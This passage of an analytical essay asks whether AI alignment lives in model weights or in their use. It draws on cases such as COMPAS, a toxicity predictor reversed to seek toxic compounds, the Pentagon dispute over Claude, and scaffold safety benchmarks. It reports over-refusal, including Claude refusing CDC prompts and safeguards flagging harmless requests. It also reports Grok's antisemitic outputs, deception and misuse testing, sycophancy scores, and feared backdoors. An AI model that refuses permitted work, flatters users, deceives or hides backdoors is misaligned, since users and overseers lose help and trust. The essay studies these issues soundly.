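Retraining destroys that record. Suppose the centre treats patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%. After retraining on the new data, the model predicts a 70% chance of survival for patients with slow tumours and 30% for those with fast ones. The centre treats the same patients as before, so the predictions come true. The model is now stable and calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, but 100 fewer patients survive than when the centre treated everybody.

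A second centre could start with the same weights and treat patients whose predicted chance is *below* 60%. Its retrained model would forecast 65% and 50%, which is also stable and calibrated, and 575 patients would survive. The two centres end up with different weights because each retrains on the results of its own policy. When a developer retrains on deployment data, the weights come to depend partly on how the model was used, whereas the case for the use view usually begins with a fixed set of weights that different people put to different uses.

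### A calibrated forecast that explains nothing

The 1954 replies to Morgenstern showed that a forecast which comes true exists, but they gave no efficient way to find it and required the outcome to respond smoothly to the forecast. The smoothness requirement rules out most decisions with a threshold, such as a school giving extra help to any student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly the outcome responds, provided that the forecasts affect only outcomes and not the features the model uses as inputs.

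In this method, the forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the outcome and keeps a running total of past errors in similar cases. She picks each new forecast so that it doesn't add to that total. Her final predictor chooses at random among all the predictors she has used. The remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This is no worse than the rate for forecasts that don't affect the outcome.

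Perdomo then shows that forecasts of this kind can be nearly useless. The example is abstract, but a bank at risk of a run illustrates it well. Suppose depositors react to a famous forecaster so strongly that the bank's true chance of failing ends up close to whatever she predicts. If she predicts 50% or less, the true chance is one percentage point higher than her forecast, and if she predicts more than 50%, it is one point lower.

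No single forecast is exactly right here. But she can forecast 50% half the time and very slightly more than 50% the other half. The bank fails 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% after the second, so the errors cancel, and no test that varies smoothly with the forecast can detect them. Her average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting 50% on a fair coin, and no constant forecast could do worse in this example.

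The bank would have failed 1% of the time if she had forecast 0%, and 99% of the time if she had forecast 100%, so either forecast would have had an error of only 0.01. The two forecasts are equally good by any measure of accuracy that treats failures and survivals symmetrically, so choosing between them requires somebody to care whether the bank fails.

### Where retraining leads

The convergence theorem in *Performative Prediction* applies when a model only weakly influences its data. A recommendation system may influence its data very strongly, because it determines what people see. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can still converge if some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

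The paper's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Suppose that

average watch time = *a* × quality + *b* × prediction.

The second term is the model's own influence. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, each new prediction at first mostly repeats the previous one. But every round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining difference between prediction and quality, so about nine-tenths of the original difference is gone after 22 rounds, whatever the first model predicted.

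If *b* is 1 or more, the predictions generally grow without limit. The platform can prevent this by penalizing large predictions in the training loss. The predictions then settle at a fixed multiple of quality, so they give the correct ranking even though the predicted watch times are wrong.

Even the ranking can be wrong if promotion affects some videos proportionally more than others. Without a penalty, the prediction for a video whose quality contributes 0.2 and whose *b* is 0.5 settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The prediction for a worse video, whose quality contributes 0.1 but whose *b* is 0.9, settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the platform ranks the worse video first. Hardt acknowledges that the stable predictions may not match quality when the strength of the feedback varies.

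The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study data that come partly from responses to the model and partly from outside forces. If at least half of the data in every round come from outside, retraining can work with feedback twice as strong as the original theorem allows, but the stable model moves as outside conditions change. Their bound on the loss from retraining grows with the total distance the stable model moves, so retraining does well when the world changes slowly and may do badly when it is volatile.

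Language models have their own feedback loop, because text written by earlier models enters the training data of later ones. Hardt treats human text as the part of that data that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose people complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time, and the first model does so 60% of the time. If each new model trains on one-tenth human text and nine-tenths text from the previous model, the models' rate rises to 63%, then 65.7%, and comes within 3 points of 90% after 22 rounds. With no human text in the data, it stays at 60%.

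Keeping all the old data makes this much slower. If developers add human-written and model-written text in the same one-to-nine ratio each round and keep it all, the gap eventually shrinks only in inverse proportion to the tenth root of the number of rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 1,000 would remove about a fifth of the gap.

These results assume unlimited data and perfect training. Hardt notes that other researchers have found that repeated training on generated text can make models lose some of the original's variety. The analysis also assumes that human writing stays fixed, which will be less accurate if people start writing more like the models they use. Converging on human text also means converging on everything people write, including scams.

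### Forecasting each action separately

In the tumour example, the predictor gives a patient's chance of survival under the treatments that patients used to get. The centre has to decide whether to treat, so it most needs the patient's chance of survival with and without treatment, which the predictor doesn't give. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) studies predictors that take a decision as an input and output the chance of the outcome under that decision.

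For the tumour patients, such a predictor would output survival chances of 70% with treatment and 65% without it for slow tumours, and 50% and 30% for fast ones. The gain from treatment is 5 points for slow tumours and 20 for fast ones. A centre that considers the side effects as bad as losing 10 points of survival would treat only the fast tumours. A centre that considers them as bad as losing 3 points would treat everybody, and one that puts them at 25 points would treat nobody. None of these centres would treat only the slow tumours.

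Kim and Perdomo call a predictor of this kind a *performative omnipredictor* if it meets the standard for an ordinary omnipredictor when each rule's loss is calculated from the outcomes that rule would cause. They prove that such predictors exist for any class of bounded losses. The predictor's size depends on the number of possible decisions and on how complicated the losses and rivals are, but not on how complicated the world is.

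The proof resembles the one for ordinary omnipredictors, except that the simulated outcomes now depend on the decision as well as the person.

The result depends on several conditions:

- **Only outcomes respond.** A student's predicted chance of graduating may affect whether she graduates, but not her past test scores. Applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better credit score fall outside the theory.
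- **Outcomes are yes-or-no, and the list of decisions is finite.**
- **The data come from randomly assigned decisions.** The centre's old records couldn't supply the four numbers, because nobody in them went untreated.

Random assignment isn't enough if the model is too simple. In an example based on one in the paper, there are two kinds of student and two support programmes. Each programme gives the kind of student it suits an 80% chance of graduating and the other kind a 20% chance. In a randomised trial, half of each kind of student graduate, and so do half of the students on each programme. A standard regression that adds one effect for the kind of student and another for the programme would predict 50% for everybody, so it couldn't be used to choose the better programme for each student.

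The guarantee can also carry over to new populations. If the developer states in advance how the mix of people might change, she can train a predictor that works for all of those mixes, as long as people of each kind still respond to each decision as they did in the trial.

Useful claims about weights are therefore still possible under performative prediction. A model can correctly forecast survival with and without radiotherapy in every centre with similar patients, whatever the centre's treatment threshold or past practice. Its accuracy will still depend on where it is used, because each centre's decisions affect it.

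Kim and Perdomo state explicitly that such a model, like an ordinary omnipredictor, can serve people with opposite aims. A company that owed the tumour patients an income for life would save the most money if nobody got radiotherapy, and it could calculate this from the same four numbers.

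## Cases of one model put to a new use

The clinic and the insurer are fictional, which makes it look easy to say what went wrong. Courts, researchers and companies have recorded several real cases in which people used a model, or a method of training models, for a new decision. In these cases it is often unclear whether the model itself had faults, and in one it is debatable whether the decision was new.

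### A cost forecast that decided who got extra care

US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and they buy commercial risk scores to find those patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score, which predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Predicting cost makes sense for a hospital's budget, but the health systems used the score to decide whom to help, assuming that the most expensive patients were the most ill.

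Spending is an unreliable measure of illness because Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Even a perfect forecast of cost can do this. In an invented example, patients A and B attend a well-funded clinic, and patients C and D attend a poor one.

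| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending per condition | Cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| C | 6 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| D | 3 | 1,200 | 3,600 |

If the programme has two places and fills them by forecast cost, A and B get them, and C, the sickest of the four, gets nothing. With a model that predicted the number of conditions, the places would go to C and A. Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar comparison with real records and found that a predictor of illness put a much larger share of Black patients in the highest-risk group than a predictor of cost did.

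One could fairly object that this is an ordinary design fault and has little to do with reuse. The health systems bought the score to find patients who needed help, but its developer had trained it to predict the wrong thing.

The objection seems right about the history, and it exposes a weakness in the use view. The developer has to choose what to predict before training starts, and training builds that choice into the weights. The argument for the use view can obscure this by giving the impression that a model produces a neutral number and that values enter only when somebody acts on it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient, seemingly effective substitutes for what people want to know may be an important source of bias in many contexts. A hospital that asked what the number predicted could have found the problem without knowing how other customers used the score.

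Even so, whether a model predicts the wrong thing depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose the finance department replaced the cost forecast with the illness forecast, and converted it to money at the average of 1,600 per condition. Each clinic has nine conditions among its patients, so each would get 14,400. At current spending, the first clinic needs 18,000 and the second 10,800. Someone might prefer the equal split as a policy, but it would no longer be a forecast. The new weights would predict the bills less accurately, even though they would be better for choosing patients.

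The case therefore supports the weak use view. It also counts against the claim that the use view frees developers of responsibility, because this developer could have foreseen the use and trained the model for it.

### A supervision score at sentencing

Northpointe designed COMPAS, a tool for assessing offenders, for a different use from the one that made it famous. According to FindLaw's text of *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the company meant it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. The scores compare the person with a group that has a similar history, and do not give the probability that the person will reoffend.

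Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and the scores also went into the reports that judges read before sentencing. One of those reports was on Eric Loomis, whom the state accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be.

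The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to consider them at sentencing. The judge did, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment.

The same score of 9 has almost opposite consequences for the offender in the two uses. It gives a corrections officer planning treatment a reason to offer him a place on a programme, and it gives a judge a reason not to let him go home. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also pointed out that only some of the purposes of sentencing concern reoffending. Even with a perfect forecast of reoffending, a judge would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the seriousness of the crime.

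Like the cancer centre, a judge needs to know how the decision would change the risk. The court cited the American Bar Association's concern that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend if held alongside higher-risk people. Someone with a score of 3 might be safer to release today than after two years in prison.

In July 2016 the court ruled that judges may consider the scores within limits. The ruling was unanimous, according to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page from equivant, the company behind COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to set the length or severity of a sentence, a use Justice Ann Walsh Bradley called "a poor fit". They may consider a score when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determining factor. These two uses are hard to separate, since deciding that an offender can't be supervised in the community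 usually means sending him to prison, and the report had warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone.

It's also uncertain whether the new use made any difference to Loomis. The trial judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted that other factors supported it. The case is therefore weak evidence that reuse did harm, but much better evidence that a written warning may not stop people from using a score for other purposes, even when both are in the same document.

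Nobody could rule out faults in COMPAS itself. Northpointe kept its method secret, and an expert witness, David Thompson, testified that judges did not know which state's population the tool compared defendants with. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the court ordered officials to attach disclaimers to the scores, including that nobody had validated the test in Wisconsin and that some studies questioned whether it disproportionately rated Black offenders as high risk. Such an error would have misdirected treatment programmes too. COMPAS still supports the weak use view, because the two decisions would differ even if the scores were perfect.

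### A toxicity predictor turned round

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a much clearer reversal. A drug company used a model that predicted toxicity to steer a design program away from harmful compounds. For a conference on the security risks of new technology, the company's scientists reversed this preference so that the program selected for toxicity, and it readily produced dangerous candidates. The scientists synthesized none of them and published their account as a warning.

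As with the chess engine that plays to lose, the aim came from a rule outside the predictor. It would be odd to blame the predictor for the reversal, because a less accurate one would also have been worse at protecting patients.

More accurate forecasts would not help either, for the same reason as with the bank and the fraudster. The developer's remaining option is to control who can run the model and what they can ask it.

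### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offers its most capable system as two products, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

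The safeguards work partly by switching models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, most Claude applications automatically send flagged questions about cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged questions about biology to Opus 5. A Fable user who asks about a software flaw may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8. Outside those areas, Fable and Mythos perform almost identically. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

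A company can reasonably answer a question for one group and block it for another, even if the groups differ only in how likely their members are to be attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helping an attacker find a software flaw does 5,000 units of harm and helping a defender find the same flaw does 1 unit of good. Answering is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 5,000 of the people who ask are attackers. If the share among the general public is 1 in 1,000, each answer does an average of 5 units of harm for about 1 unit of good, so the company should block it. If checking applicants cuts the share to 1 in 100,000, the average harm falls to 0.05 units, and the company should answer.

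The safeguards also inconvenience honest users. When Anthropic released the first pair of products in June, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered, rightly or wrongly, in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic later adjusted the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

So far this supports the use view, since the developer treats one set of weights as acceptable in one product and too risky in another. But Anthropic relies on the model view in its safety testing. It tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or cooperating with a user's misuse, and found a low level, similar to Opus 4.8's. It then concluded that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference makes sense only if at least some of the behaviour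 comes from the weights and persists when the scaffold changes.

How well a test of Mythos predicts what Fable will do probably depends on the behaviour being tested. Fable's safeguards screen for dangerous questions about security and biology, so they would not stop a model from lying about whether it had finished a spreadsheet. If Mythos tends to lie about spreadsheets, Fable very likely does too. But the safeguards are meant to reduce cooperation with misuse, so a test of Mythos could overstate how much help an attacker would get from Fable. These two products, built from the same weights, provide some support for both views.

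### The Pentagon dispute

Safeguards that suit the public can be wrong for a specialist. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentions the incident in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) while recounting a much larger disagreement over what the government could do with Claude.

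The court describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. National security agencies use separate models called Claude Gov, which have much weaker safeguards. A monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see them and the monitor can't intervene. The usage policy for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) is only a contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't see what the department asks the model to do.

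That policy permitted many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, he designated it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from supplying sensitive military systems.

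The two sides were arguing about which decisions the department could use Claude for. Anthropic's reasons for the two restrictions were different, however, and only one of them depended much on how good the model was. It thought that lethal autonomous warfare was beyond what Claude could do reliably, given how grave a mistake would be. An error rate that is tolerable in a summary of foreign news may be intolerable in a weapon, and a better model might eventually meet the higher standard. Its objection to mass surveillance was mainly that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more accurate model would make that problem worse. (Anthropic did also worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which a better model might fix.)

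The government's case was closer to the view that alignment belongs to the model. Under Secretary of War Emil Michael wrote that the department would be operating a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. A hidden bias would be in the model's weights, so a contract about permitted uses would not remove it.

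The California court found almost nothing in the record to support these fears about Claude in particular. Once Anthropic delivers a model, the company can't access it, change it or shut it down. To alter the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

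Two federal courts have now ruled on the designations, with opposite results:

- **California, 27 August 2026.** The district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a proper chance to respond, and had gone beyond the procurement law it relied on. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.
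- **Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026.** A federal appeals court considered a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and upheld it by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

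On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court probably would, but the September ruling still stood then.

Neither ruling settles whether Claude would be safe in the two disputed uses, because the courts had to decide what the government may do to a supplier. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model was "still unpredictable", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern is about the model, and it applies to every supplier's model, including any the department might buy instead.

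The dispute is the use view's clearest example of people fighting over a use while the weights stay the same. A general who got "all lawful uses" would have received the same Claude Gov under a different contract. But a customer may have good reason to ask about the weights whatever the use. If Claude really had contained a backdoor, it would have been dangerous in a supply office as well as in a weapon.

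### The same methods with a censor's list

In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a similar argument about alignment methods rather than models. They describe these methods as tools that work for any purpose. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about making bombs, and a government can have a developer train it in the same way to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

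Ball and Hackemann cite China, whose internet regulator reportedly expects developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of them concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The regulator also expects 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether the model's answers are "safe". A Western safety team would recognise most of this procedure but object to the list of prompts to refuse.

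This supports the use view less than it may appear to, because training on a different list produces a different model. The comparison therefore can't show that one set of weights is aligned in one place and misaligned in another. It does show that a model can be aligned with its developer's intentions and still serve users badly. Ball and Hackemann count something as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge their decisions. A perfectly obedient model could meet either condition.

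They do not want alignment research to stop, since models without safeguards can also do serious harm. They also consider the reply that a government bent on censorship has other means, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. That reply is fair but incomplete, because a slanted answer from a product people can use is usually harder to notice than a ban.

Their evidence is more useful for judging how deep in a system a tendency sits, which the other cases leave open. They distinguish controls that a developer applies to the training text, to the model after its first stage of training, and to the finished product through instructions and filters. Controls of the last kind are inexpensive and easy to change, and they leave the weights alone. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then saw a refusal replace it. The weights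 had evidently produced the criticism, and something outside them, presumably a filter, removed it.

Changes in the chatbot Grok's behavior also seem to have come from its instructions. Its tone shifted quickly after its owner, Elon Musk, publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" was among the changes that led to antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. This seems to support the use view, because new instructions apparently turned a usable product into an appalling one with no change to the weights. But the instruction was vague and didn't mention Hitler, so something in the weights must have connected it with that response, and another model might have told rude jokes instead.

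The clearest evidence against the strong use view comes from the training text. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models censored themselves when people wrote to them in Simplified Chinese. Their developers had not necessarily intended this. The models had learned from Chinese text that reflects years of government control. A company in Singapore that built a homework app on one of these models could inherit the censorship even if it had no political purpose and there was no instruction or filter to remove.

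## Experiments that keep the model and change its setting

The Grok episode involved only one model, so it can't show how another would have responded to the same instructions. Researchers can test this by running several models in the same set of scaffolds. They can then work out how much of the variation in behaviour is associated with the model, how much with the setting, and how much with particular pairings of the two.

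### Dividing up the variation

Suppose two models answer the same safety questions in a plain chat and in a scaffold with a critic, meaning a second call to the model that reviews its first answer. Here are two invented sets of results, as percentages of safe answers:

| | Model A, plain | Model A, critic | Model B, plain | Model B, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic affects both models alike | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
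| Critic affects them in opposite ways | 90 | 60 | 60 | 90 |

The average is 75 in both rows. Statisticians measure variation by squaring each score's distance from the average and adding the squares, which gives 500 for the top row. In that row, model A averages 85 and model B averages 65. If every score equaled its model's average, all four would be 10 points from 75 and the squares would add up to 400. The model therefore accounts for 400/500, or 80%, of the variation. The same calculation for the scaffold gives 100/500, or 20%. Statisticians call this share η² (eta squared).

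In the bottom row, both models and both scaffolds average 75, so each factor has an η² of 0. All of the variation is an *interaction*, meaning the critic's effect depends on the model. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the critic did nothing, although it changed each model's score by 30 points.

η² also depends on what counts as one result. The entries in the table are percentages over many questions. If researchers analysed each answer separately, scoring it 1 if safe and 0 if not, most of the variation would be between one answer and the next. The model's share in the top row would drop from 80% to about 5%, even though model A would still be 20 points safer.

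### Six models in four scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models 2,617 test questions in four settings:

- **Direct.** The model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct.** The model can reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question.
- **Critic.** A second call reviews the answer, and the model may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** One call splits the question into parts, and separate calls answer the parts without seeing the original. A final call sees the original question and combines their answers.

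The questions came from four benchmarks that test for social bias (BBQ), belief in common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusal of the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench), and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
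| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All answers | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

(Gemini's figures leave out the sycophancy test, on which no other model scored above 49% directly, so they flatter it.)

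On average, ReAct and the critic each changed the result by less than a point, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce produced one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation between individual answers and the choice of model for 1.5%, so neither explains much of it. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1%, mainly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. When asked directly, the models scored 91% on BBQ and 34% on sycophancy. Most of the variation, 77.6%, was unexplained, as one would expect with single yes-or-no answers. The scaffold's 0.5% includes the full 7.3-point drop under map-reduce, so a small share of the variation (η²) doesn't guarantee that a scaffold is harmless.

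The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times as large as the scaffold's own effect. Map-reduce lowered the average score on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 64.2% but raised the score on the refusal test by about 8 points. Some combinations had much larger effects. On TruthfulQA, the critic raised DeepSeek's score by 9.7 points and map-reduce lowered it by 37.8, a gap of 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

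The sycophancy results look a lot like the bottom row of the invented table. Map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company that wanted a less sycophantic model would find Opus ahead by 38 points in a direct test, but by only 2.4 points in a product built on map-reduce.

Part of the damage from map-reduce came from missing answer options. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the parts almost never included the options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Opus answered 189 of them safely when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring them recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, and none of it for Llama. A real product might not show the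 same drop, because customers who type open questions have no answer options to lose. But a scaffold that loses answer options could also lose other important details, such as a patient's allergies.

In another experiment, Gringras kept the scaffold's structure the same, with four calls, and changed only what the reviewing calls had to look for. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, all six models were less accurate on BBQ than when they were asked directly. The size of the drop depended heavily on the weights, and was 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. The models became much more likely to answer that they couldn't tell, even when the passage contained the answer.

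### Thirty-four models and 200 radiology questions

The setting mattered much more in an experiment by Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), reported in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 models from seven families, including Llama and Qwen, 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under each of six conditions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. A high-risk error was also dangerously overconfident if the model kept choosing the same answer when asked repeatedly.

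| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's passage supporting the correct answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same passage with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
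| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The condition accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy, the model's family for 9%, and the interaction between the two for 6%. The corresponding shares were 45%, 8% and 4% for high-risk errors, and 38%, 17% and 8% for dangerous overconfidence.

This 43% is not comparable with the 0.5% for scaffolds, because Wind and colleagues divided up the variation between percentages, each covering 200 questions, whereas Gringras divided up that between single answers.

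The 43% also depends heavily on the clinicians' passages. The clinicians knew the correct answers, so Wind and colleagues treat this condition as an upper bound, not as something a hospital could deploy. Average accuracy ranges over 21 points across all six conditions, but over less than 5 points across the four without such a passage. The analysis also groups models by family, although they range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Differences between a small Qwen and a large one fall into the 42% of the variation in accuracy that neither family nor condition explains. The study therefore doesn't establish that the condition matters more than the choice of an individual model.

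The study shows that a change of setting can improve accuracy while worsening safety. Moving from a single search to a multi-step search raised accuracy by 2 points but also raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. Compared with giving the models no extra text, the multi-step search reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 models and increased it in 18. A hospital could not tell from the averages which group its model would be in.

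In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found that the model being tested had a large effect on its scores. In their tests, an auditor model probes a target model over several turns, and a judge model scores the conversation. The target's partial η² was 0.52, against 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (Partial η² compares a factor only with the variation that the other factors don't explain, so the figures can add up to more than 1.) Some of the targets were versions whose refusals researchers had disabled, but the results were similar for the intact models alone. When Gautam and colleagues added a stronger model as auditor and judge, the target's figure fell to 0.46 and the auditor's rose to 0.39.

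The share of variation in behaviour that the model explains therefore depends on how much the models in an experiment differ and how much their settings differ. If a researcher puts very similar models in very different settings, for example, the setting will explain most of the variation.

### The same instructions for three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues changed only the written instructions. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, Llama-4-Scout and the much older GPT-4o under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders, who didn't know which instructions a model had received, scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer.

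The paper illustrates the instructions with a patient on the blood-pressure drug lisinopril who asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. A reply that scores 2 might give a level of confidence, state the assumption that the patient's kidneys are healthy, and name a blood test that would check the advice.

The averages below cover the 12 questions that left out something important:

| Model | Plain instructions | Ask for missing details first | Propose a plan first | Help the user check the answer |
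|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help with checking raised Claude to the maximum score on all 12 questions but did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama's average fell, though with so few questions the drop could be due to chance. GPT-4o's result also needs some caution. In the lisinopril illustration, GPT-4o gives the kind of reply that scores 2, so it can evidently follow such an instruction, but 12 questions are too few to show how often it does.

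This is a very clear interaction between model and instructions, and it supports the weak use view, because neither alone would have been enough to predict the score. But Claude's responsiveness to instructions is a fact about its weights. The request for a plan also raised Claude's average score for letting users steer the process from 0 to 1.50, while Llama scored 0 on that measure in all 60 of its transcripts. A customer who intends to control a product through written instructions would want to know how responsive a model is to them before designing the product.

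### The same models deciding for a court and a bank

Using a model differently can also mean using it for a different purpose. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had models decide cases that an organisation had already decided. Ten models judged 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and five of them also assessed applicants from an old German credit dataset.

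Weller and Barkett used the decisions of each organisation and each model to estimate how much weight it gave to each feature of a case. They compared each organisation's list of weights with each model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If the court gives a weight of 2 to a long delay and 1 to a missing lawyer, while a model gives them 1 and 2, the similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/(√5 × √5), or 0.8.

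For the court, models with more similar weights also reached the court's verdict more often. The correlation was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For the bank it was 0.77, but only 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. The bank result is hard to interpret because no model did much better than chance. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, the models were right between 44% and 54% of the time, while a simple formula fitted to the bank's decisions was right 71.5% of the time.

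Matching one organisation well did not mean that a model matched the other. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast both had a similarity of 0.84 with the court, but slightly below 0 with the bank. Models with similar accuracy also treated the bank's applicants very differently. GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% of them and was right 48% of the time, while DeepSeek V3.2 approved 5.5% and was right 53% of the time.

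Weller and Barkett also tried telling the models how the organisation had weighted each feature. This raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity from −0.21 to about 0.7 for the court, but no model got above 0.21 for the bank. Feedback could also backfire. After Grok was told that it had approved fewer applicants than the bank, its approval rate rose from 37.5% to 99.5%.

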